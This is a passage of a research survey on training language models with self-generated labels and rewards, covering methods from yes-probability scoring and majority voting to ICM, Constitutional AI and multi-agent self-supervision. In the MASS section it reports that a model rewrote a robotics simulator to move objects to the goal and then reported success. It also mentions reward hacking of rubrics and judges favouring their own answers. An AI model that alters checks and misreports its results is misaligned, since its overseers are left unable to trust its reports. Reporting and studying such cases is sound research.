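A model without DPO training has no such before-and-after difference to read. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, instead ask the model whether an answer is good and measure how likely it is to reply "Yes". Their method is called Implicit Preference Optimization and is unrelated to the IPO loss in the OSP experiments. The score is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

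where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two words as the first token of the reply. In one published example, the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. A correct program scores 0.67. A program with an extra line that returns the wrong value for the second number scores 0.35. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare.

On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, eight small instruction-tuned models reached average accuracies between 60% and 78% when answers were scored by the probability of "yes", and between 17% and 50% with the five-point prompt. Much of that difference comes from ties, which count as errors. For GPT-4o-mini, Garg and colleagues also report 80.9% accuracy when the model compares the two answers directly, compared with 82.6% for the probability of "yes" and 54.4%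 for the five-point prompt. For a model that can compare answers well, reading the probability adds little over direct comparison.

The signal can also be badly wrong. Llama 3.2 1B picked the correct mathematical solution in 23% of pairs before instruction tuning and 88% after. Llama 3 8B Instruct picked the better answer in 24% of easy chat pairs, compared with 93% for a trained reward model. Accuracy so far below 50% means the probability depends on some feature other than quality, perhaps style or length.

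Garg and colleagues also needed some outside labels. They wrote a separate question for each category, such as code or safety, and chose the wording by testing candidates on 50 labelled pairs per category. Using the wrong category's question lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 77.7% to 58.4%.

Mistral-7B-Instruct generated four answers to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and was then trained with DPO on the answers with the highest and lowest probability of "yes". Its average score on five tests rose from 50.8% to 54.4%. The paper prints 53.5% as the starting average, but the five scores it lists average 50.8%. Training on labels from an outside reward model gave 53.1%, and training on labels from the five-point prompt gave 48.0%. More than half of the gain came from a win rate that did not correct for length, and each result comes from a single run on 500 questions per test.

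The score of a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B rose from 7.8% to 13.2%, but nearly all of the gain came from one set of science questions, on which fine-tuning had earlier lowered the model's score by 10 points. The evidence that the method helps the smaller model is therefore weak.

### Agreement among sampled answers

When a question has a short final answer, a model can answer it many times and count how often each result appears. If correct reasoning leads to one result and mistakes lead to many, the most common result is likely to be correct. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, a method from 2024, turns this agreement into preferences between whole answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) turns it into a reward:

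$$r(x,y_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common result}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a_i$ is the final result in answer $y_i$. Suppose that five of eight answers end in 42, two in 40 and one in 36. The five answers ending in 42 get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. Training makes answers that score above the group's average of 0.625 more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight agree, there is nothing to learn. Because the method needs no labels, a model can even train on the questions in a test before answering them, which explains the name.

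### Confidence as a reward

Voting does not work for an essay or a piece of advice, which has no final result to count. Intuitor, a method from 2025, rewards the model's confidence in each token instead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give its reward, called self-certainty, as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

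where $|y|$ is now the number of tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is the average distance between the model's predictions and a blind guess.

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if the model gives each token a probability of 25%. If it gives one token 70% and the others 10% each, self-certainty is 0.43. If it gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, self-certainty is 2.08. Other methods reward low entropy or the log-probability of the whole answer, which also has a theoretical justification.

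A confident model can still be wrong. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) notes that such label-free methods depend heavily on the model's initial capability. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the reward. For only three problems, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct. For the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer that was already most likely, whether right or wrong.

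### Learning from the majority's solution

A reward of 0 or 1 gives no information about where a solution went wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, use agreement to correct answers token by token. Their method, U-OPSD, appeared in August 2026:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. If fewer than half reach the same result, training skips the problem.
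2. The longest solution that reaches the majority result becomes the reference, $y^+$.
3. A frozen copy of the model reads the problem and the reference, then predicts each next token of a solution that disagreed, $y^-$.
4. The model in training, which sees only the problem, learns to make the same predictions.

The loss for one disagreeing solution is

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y^+,y^-_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^-_{<t})\big)$$

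For instance, a disagreeing solution may have reached "6 × 7 = 4", and the model gives 0 a probability of 60% as the next digit. The frozen copy has a solution containing 42 in its context, so it might give 2 a probability of 90%. Training then raises the probability of 2 at the digit where the mistake occurred.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics. In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes out long reasoning before it answers.

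| Training | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| TTRL | 41.8% | 43.5% | 77.0% |
| Intuitor | 42.0% | 43.5% | 76.6% |
| U-OPSD | 49.5% | 54.3% | 78.0% |
| Same approach with correct solutions | 46.3% | 52.0% | 78.0% |

The model's own majority solutions worked at least as well as correct solutions when used as references. In a sample of 64 training problems, 94% had a clear majority result, and 87% of those results were correct. The references had to include the reasoning, because the trained model did worse than the untrained one when the frozen copy received only the final result.

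Li and colleagues chose the best of six checkpoints by benchmark score, which requires the correct answers, and they have not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds. They ran TTRL and Intuitor themselves under the same short training budget, so these methods might do better with other settings. Even after U-OPSD, the 8B model in non-thinking mode scored more than 20 points below the original model in thinking mode. The training may mostly bring out reasoning that Qwen3 could already do.

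### How far label-free rewards scale

If these rewards kept working, a developer could train on unlimited unlabelled questions. To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a large set of mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers. Accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising, and the best settings only delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, so the researchers recommend label-free rewards for adapting a model to a limited set of questions.

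One of their experiments also shows why better scores do not prove that the labels were good. They trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong, and it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Training directly on those two problems had also corrected its answers to them, so it probably only needed to become more confident, and almost any training that made it so would have worked.

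### Random rewards as a control

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested a more extreme case by rewarding answers at random, regardless of quality. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. It also reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition.

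*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and also found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that this training activates stored answers.
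- **A bias in the training algorithm.** The algorithm limits, or clips, the size of each update. This may favour answers that the model already finds likely, including the code-like reasoning that helps Qwen with mathematics. Other researchers calculate that the bias is too small to matter and find gains in some models outside the Qwen family.
- **An underestimated starting score.** Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out. If the starting prompt does not suit the model, training can raise its score simply by teaching it the format.

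*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. This suggests that the prompt itself can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

The random-reward control casts doubt on Qwen models' gains in mathematics in studies without one, especially on older benchmarks. One example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from process-based self-rewarding on MATH, the source of the MATH-500 problems. That experiment used DPO on a model that had already learned from worked solutions, so the effect may be smaller there. U-OPSD also lacks a random control, but it improved Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode by 11 points on AIME 2025 and 5.5 on MATH-500. If the gains came from memorised MATH-500 answers,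 the larger gain should have been on MATH-500.

This doubt doesn't apply to every self-training result. Chen and colleagues got their gains with Llama and Mistral models on general requests. In the SAO experiment, random labels made Gemma much worse.

### Labels that predict one another

DICE needs a model that has already learned from preferences, and voting needs questions with a single answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by using pretrained models with no further training to label statements such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" as true or false.

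A base model is poor at this when it sees one statement at a time. Llama's accuracy was 48% at recognising correct solutions to GSM8K problems, 50% at comparing answers from Alpaca, a dataset of user requests, and 60% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels many statements together. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

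$$U(D) = \lambda \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is a statement, $y_i$ its label, and $D\setminus(x_i,y_i)$ all the other labelled statements, which the model reads as examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Suppose the labels favour honesty and correct code, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other three. The sum of the logarithms is then −0.42. Labels that favour honesty but also cheating follow no obvious concept, so the probabilities might drop to 0.4 and the sum to −3.67.

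Labels that favour lying and cheating would also follow a consistent pattern. But the model has learned from its training text what "harmless" usually means, so it should find them less likely. (The probabilities in this example are invented.)

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. Give eight statements random labels.
2. Pick another statement, usually one with a logical link to a statement that already has a label. The search can also return to earlier labels and correct them.
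3. Choose the label that the model finds most likely after reading the other labelled statements.
4. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new labels if the total score rises. If it changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ decreases during the search.

Step 5 lets the search move away from a poor set of labels early on. The search accepts a drop of 5 points 61% of the time when $T$ is 10, and less than 1% of the time when $T$ is 1. On average, the search takes between two and four steps per statement. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

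### Results against human labels

The table shows accuracy on new statements after fine-tuning with labels from different sources. The models are Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. In the last task, the model decides which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Labels from the dataset | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
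| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Better response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM comes within about a point of the correct labels on three tasks and beats human labels on Alpaca. Each human training label for Alpaca came from one person, while each test label was a majority of four people's judgments, so ICM may have done better because single judgments are noisy. On the gender task, five human annotators reached about 60% accuracy, so their labels would have been poor training data.

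Wen and colleagues also compared ICM labels with labels that had the same overall accuracy but random mistakes. The ICM labels always gave better results, perhaps because their mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. The comparison rules out the explanation that the model simply tolerates noise. Starting the search with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. Removing the check for contradictions did little harm on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search nearly always ended with the same label for every statement.

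These experiments started from base models, which OSP and SAO did not. The Llama models had no earlier preference training, so their labels could not simply repeat what such training had taught them. The statements still came from outside data, and people wrote the task description and the rule about contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the search as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

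### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, then used ICM to train a reward model and an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. Real training conversations are too long for a model to read hundreds at once, so the researchers instead split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one, used it to relabel the one left out, and repeated this for every part.

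The reward model learned from 5,000 pairs that the pretrained model had labelled. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 79%, about 6 points higher than that of a reward model trained on 512 human-labelled pairs. Compared with 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly better for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was worse for Claude 4 Sonnet, mainly because human labels helped on two difficult sets of chat and mathematics questions.

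The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models need less human data. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell somewhat short of the correct labels with Llama 8B but roughly matched them with Llama 70B. However, the stronger Claude model gained more from good human labels than the weaker one did, perhaps because it could learn finer distinctions from them.

Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one assistant with each reward model, for 250,000 episodes each. The assistant trained without human labels matched the other on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. The scores came from Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which may itself have learned from human preferences. No people compared the two assistants directly, so the result shows only that this reward model gives them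 similar average scores.

### When the concept is not salient

ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning those it readily applies when it reads the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and counted that poem as the better one. They told Llama 70B only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance.

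The model could not have learned this preference from its training. The same problem would arise with a company's unusual policy or one person's taste, however capable the model is. A related risk is that the labels are consistent but reflect a different concept from the one the developer intended.

Wen and colleagues therefore suggest that people write a constitution, a list of principles for the model's behaviour, and use ICM to label which answers follow each principle better. People would then check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

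## Written principles in place of preference labels

Wen and colleagues' proposal to have a model apply a constitution builds on earlier work at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers by writing short principles and having language models apply them, without human labels showing which answers were harmful. Developers of much larger models have since used written criteria in a similar way, instead of just asking the model which answer it prefers.

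### Constitutional AI, step by step

The procedure starts with a model that has already learned from human preferences to be helpful, but not to refuse. In the first stage, this model rewrites its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The model points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
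3. The model rewrites the answer, which now advises against the idea.
4. The model repeats the criticism and rewriting until it has four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

The second stage resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that a language model supplies the labels about harm:

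1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, reads both answers with a principle from another list of 16. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The feedback model's probabilities for the letters A and B become the label.
4. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to score well on it.

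As in OSP, probabilities worked much better than hard labels. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore limited them to between 40% and 60%, so a 99% preference counted as 60%.

A model labelled the 182,831 comparisons about harm used to train the reward model, but people still labelled the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. The model that wrote and revised the first answers had also been trained on human preferences. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the rest from examples. The researchers also wrote worked examples of criticising, revising and labelling.

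Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison favours the new method, because the researchers told these workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The older human labels came from workers without that instruction, who often rewarded evasion. The result therefore shows that developers can change principles without collecting new labels, which is a practical advantage, but it does not show that a model recognises harm better than people do.

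The ablations don't isolate the effect of the principles either. Using more principles made no clear difference to how harmless the revisions were, and writing a criticism first helped small models but barely helped large ones. The wording of the principles did seem to matter when the assistant was overtrained and became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and had the impression that the answers improved.

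### The same checkpoint as judge and student

In Constitutional AI, the feedback came from a different model than the one being trained. Google researchers tested a closer match between the two models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where they trained the smallest version of PaLM 2. The table shows how often people preferred the model's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers before.

| Source of the judgments | Summaries | Helpfulness |
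|---|---|---|
| People, through a reward model | 73% | 64% |
| The largest PaLM 2, through a reward model | 71% | 63% |
| The smallest PaLM 2, through a reward model | 68% | not reported |
| The smallest PaLM 2, scoring answers directly | 74% | 66% |

For summaries, the small judge was the same size as the model being trained, but the two differed because the model being trained had also learned from Reddit summaries. For helpfulness, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint, and training the model on its own scores improved it about as much as training it on human labels.

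To score an answer directly, the judge rates it from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 10%, 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 30%, the score is 7.2. Reinforcement learning uses this score, rescaled to between −1 and 1, as the reward. The judge stays frozen but scores new answers throughout training, so there is no reward model to become outdated.

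This is stronger evidence for self-training than most of the benchmark results, because people judged the outcome. The starting model had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning, so it is also closer than OSP's Mistral to a model with no earlier preference training. However, the prompts came from a human preference dataset, and the instruction tuning may also have reflected human choices.

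Judge accuracy was again a poor predictor of the trained model's win rate. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 was a much less accurate judge than the largest, but the models trained on their labels won 68% and 71% of comparisons respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test with two models, however, more accurate labels gave a significantly higher win rate.

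The researchers also tested whether written criteria improved the judge's accuracy. Replacing a basic question about which answer was better with detailed rating instructions raised the largest model's accuracy on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4% and on harmlessness from 69.4% to 70.1%, but lowered it on helpfulness from 67.8% to 67.6%. A capable model could apparently judge summaries well without being told what makes one better.

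### DeepSeek-V3's votes

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a model's own judgments to train a much larger system. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that rules and tests can provide rewards for much of mathematics and programming, but not for most other requests. For those, DeepSeek followed the constitutional approach and used DeepSeek-V3's own votes on the quality of answers as feedback to train it. The outside input was the additional constitutional text. DeepSeek reports a significant improvement in subjective evaluations but gives no figure and no comparison with training without the votes.

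Combining several judgments can make a judge slightly more accurate by canceling random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the judgments share. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), voting raised a separately trained 27-billion-parameter judge's average score on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 70.6 with 8 judgments and to 71.0 with 32. Bai and colleagues also found a small benefit from averaging five judgments. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, however, averaging several judgments, each with written reasoning, lowered agreement with people.

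A model acting as judge may favor its own answers. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rated how well answers from three models met the user's goal. It gave its own answers average scores between 4.92 and 5.00, and those of Qwen and Kimi between 3.67 and 4.48. Its answers may actually have been better, and self-preference matters less in self-training, where the model compares only its own answers. But scores this close to the maximum would leave almost no differences to learn from.

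### Kimi K2's critic

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. The Kimi team describes it as "its own critic" on tasks whose results a program cannot check. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Some criteria state the assistant's general values, and others are meant to block known forms of reward hacking. Human annotators wrote additional rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria can be mandatory, but K2 can weigh the others against its own judgment.

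Moonshot tries to keep the critic accurate by updating it with K2's answers and their verified results while K2 trains on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. Learning to recognise correct solutions is meant to improve the critic's judgment on other tasks. The verified results don't depend on the critic's own judgments, so regular updates from them could limit drift. But a critic that recognises a correct proof may still prefer an essay that is too long, and no checkable result would correct that preference.

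During supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets to teach K2 to judge. This is preference augmentation, which Zhai and colleagues say proficient models can omit. They based that claim on Mistral 7B, a far less capable model than K2. Moonshot may have included the step because it had the data. Its description of the method does not include results without this step or without the critic, so we cannot tell from K2 whether either was necessary.

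In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi team extends the practice to coding and search agents. Judges evaluate the agents' work as well as chat answers, supplementing rewards from verified results. The criteria include relevance, the right level of detail and the visual quality of the agent's output. The team uses several alternative rubrics, which makes it harder for the model to exploit any one of them. The team does not specify whether K2.5 judges itself or a separate model does, except that for some visual puzzles the judge is Kimi K2, the model on which K2.5 is built. The team does not isolate the effect of these judges either.

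### Resolving conflicts between criteria

Criteria can pull in different directions, since a detailed answer to a dangerous request may be both helpful and harmful. K2 has some freedom to settle such conflicts itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, settle them with a formula. Their model rates its own answers for helpfulness, $H$, and safety, $S$, each between −1 and 1, and the reward is

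$$R = S\cdot H + 2S = S\,(H+2)$$

Because $H+2$ is at least 1, the reward always has the same sign as $S$, so every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. For instance, a useful guide to a crime with $H = 0.9$ and $S = -0.8$ gets −2.32, while an unhelpful refusal with $H = -0.5$ and $S = 0.9$ gets 1.35.

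Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval by 13 points. The model also scored 0.88 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, 0.15 above the best alternative method. However, it had first learned to reason about safety from examples written by GPT-4o, which may explain part of the improvement. The prompts came from existing datasets.

### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

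Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, apply self-judgment to whole research projects instead of single answers. In their method, MASS, Qwen3.6-27B plans the work, carries it out and evaluates the results:

1. The model writes a workflow, which divides a task among several copies of itself. The workflow gives each copy a role, instructions and a description of what to deliver, and sets the order in which they work.
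2. The model carries out the workflow and compares the resulting files with the best so far. It keeps the better version and uses its own comments to write the next workflow.
3. After this search, the model runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the 15 highest-ranked runs, after removing the workflow from the main prompt. The model thus learns to organise the work without instructions.
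5. The updated model starts again from step 1.

Yuan and colleagues had little success when they fine-tuned a model only to imitate its best answers. MASS also uses imitation, but the model produced the examples with the help of a workflow that is left out during training, so they give the model something to learn beyond its usual behaviour.

GPT-5.5 wrote the 12 tasks, which covered finance, robotics and pharmacy. Eight supplied training examples, three served as tests, and the researchers dropped one because the search found no workflow that improved on the starting point. On the test tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the trained model to the original 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The lead after one cycle came from the robotics task, where the trained model won 68.3% of the judgments. It won fewer than half on each of the other two.

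The model also became a better judge, although the training included no examples of judging. Its agreement with the two outside models rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. That is a much larger gain than Yuan and colleagues found, but it measures agreement with other language models, not with people.

Judging was not the main obstacle in the search for workflows. Replacing Qwen with GPT-5.5 as the judge helped less than replacing it as both judge and planner. Even with Qwen in every role, the search found workflows for 11 of the 12 tasks whose results the outside judges unanimously preferred to the original model's. These replacements show that a stronger judge and planner help, but they don't measure how much Qwen's own rankings contribute to training. Keeping 15 of 18 runs is not very selective, and Lee and colleagues do not compare it with choosing runs at random.

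Much of the first cycle's gain came from using an ability the model already had. Without being told to, the original model delegated work in 1 of 110 runs, compared with 48 after one cycle and 87 after two. When the researchers told the original model to organise a team, it did so every time. When both models received that instruction, the trained model's win rate across 11 tasks was 53.5%, down from 62.4% without it.

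The averages also make the results on public benchmarks look more impressive than they are. MLR-Bench and AstaBench require a complete piece of research, and a missing paper or report scores zero.

| Measure | Original | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench, average score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, papers finished out of 60 | 31 | 36 | 50 |
| MLR-Bench, average score of finished papers | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
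| AstaBench, criteria met | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| AstaBench, reports finished out of 120 | 60 | 69 | 91 |
| AstaBench, criteria met by finished reports | 10.5% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks solved | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The trained model finished more papers and reports, but those it finished were no better on average. Its finished work may include harder tasks that the original model could not complete, so the average does not prove that quality stayed the same or fell. Finishing more often is useful in itself. Delegation does not explain the gain on MLR-Bench, because none of the models delegated work there. Scores fell slightly on the two programming benchmarks.

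No outside model's judgments enter the training, but the tasks and the rules for running a team come from outside. The model also runs code and uses public data, so a failed program can reveal an error that the model would have missed if it had only read its own work. This check has limits. In one robotics run, the trained model's pushing and lever tests failed, and it then changed the simulator to move objects straight towards the goal and reported success. The outside judges still preferred its work to the original model's in five of six judgments.

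### Do principles count as external data?

A constitution comes from outside the model, but it is arguably not data. It contains no prompts, answers or labels, and it doesn't have to grow with the training set. For example, the second stage of Constitutional AI used 16 principles to produce 182,831 labels. The model also has to know what "harmful" or "polite" means before it can apply a principle. Detailed instructions had little effect in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, and SAO succeeded with four brief criteria, which suggests that much of the judging skill was already in the model.

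A few words can still determine what all the labels reward. If the instruction asked for the more harmful answer instead of the less harmful one, most of the labels would reverse, though the model's knowledge would not change. People can also revise the principles after reading the trained model's answers, as Bai and colleagues did, so their opinions of those answers influence training even if nobody labels any pairs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with poems about the sun, one sentence about the reader's taste would have supplied the preference that the model could not guess.

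Whether written principles count as outside data should depend on how much of the judgment they leave to the model. If the text asks only for polite and harmless answers, the model still has to work out which answers qualify. A rubric for a single question can leave much less to the model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that rubrics include the essential facts and reasoning steps of a correct answer, ideally with guidance from human experts. A judge with such a rubric is partly checking answers against a key, so it makes sense to count the rubric as outside data.

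A model trained with general principles can do without preference labels, but people still choose what it should prefer when they write the principles. Kimi K2 uses more outside input than this. It also relies on annotators' rubrics for particular kinds of instruction and on preference datasets used to train it to judge.

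## Why a model can gain from its own judgments

Many of the models in these experiments improved after training on labels that they, or earlier copies of them, had produced. It is not obvious how this can work, because a model that can identify the better of its answers could presumably have written that answer every time, and if it can't identify the better answer, its labels contain nothing it can learn from.

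### The no-new-information objection

Information theory gives the puzzle a precise form. Let $W$ stand for the facts or preferences that a model should learn, $\theta$ for its parameters before self-training, and $\theta'$ for its parameters afterwards. The argument has four steps:

1. In a closed loop, the model generates all its training data, so the data depend on $W$ only through $\theta$.
2. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. Therefore $I(W;\theta') \le I(W;\theta)$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.
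3. A model can give better answers only if it gains information about what the right answers are.
4. So self-training cannot improve the model's answers.

Step 1 is rarely exactly true, because most methods take their prompts from outside. But prompts alone contain no answers or judgments, so they are unlikely to explain the gains. The mistake is in step 3. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would always be right, without having learned anything new about the question.

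*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) accepts that self-training creates no information. It proposes that a model contains "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract, and that self-training reduces the computation needed to use it.

Other researchers have made the same point about information in general. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an encrypted text. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the original, so in the standard theory decryption adds no information. But for a reader with limited computing power, decryption makes the information usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. The rules already determine what good play is, but working it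 out takes an enormous amount of computation.

The rules of the game determined who won when AlphaZero played itself, but a language model that judges its own output has no such independent check. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that more computation can improve access to the information in fixed data but cannot add to that information, while observation or independent verification can.

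In some of the earlier results, training seems to have made it easier for the model to use knowledge it already had. The model trained with MASS could already organise a team when told to, but only after training did it usually do so unprompted. Self-training similarly raised Gemma's win rates but hardly changed its scores on knowledge tests.

### Sharpening

A model's output can fail to show what it knows because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose the first word of an answer has a 60% chance of being "A" and a 40% chance of being "B". Ten equally likely continuations follow "A", so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. One continuation of "B" has a 90% chance, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, starts with "A" and misses the most probable answer overall.

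Finding a model's most likely complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so probably no efficient method works for every model. But computing the probability of a written answer is easy, so a model can score candidates even when it cannot find the best one directly. It could generate many answers to every question and keep the best, but that takes a lot of computation each time a user asks something. Training on the best answers does this search in advance, so the model can then give a good answer on the first attempt.

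Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. A self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$ is any score that the model itself gives to an answer, and sharpening moves the model towards the answers that score highest. Their theorems use the simplest such score, the answer's log-probability under the starting model:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

Let $y^*(x)$ be the answer with the highest probability, which can be called the model's favourite. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

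$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the trained model must give the starting model's favourite answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. In practice, a probability above 50% is enough. If an answer has more than half of the total probability, each of its tokens also has more than half of the probability at its step, so greedy decoding will always find it.

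### Coverage

A model can learn to prefer its favourite only if the favourite turns up among the answers it samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

An answer with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ samples on average to appear, so the coefficient is the average number of samples needed to see the favourite once. A small coefficient means good coverage. Prompts with rare favourites dominate the average. If half the prompts have a favourite with a probability of 50% and the other half have one with a probability of 1%, the coefficient is $(2+100)/2 = 51$.

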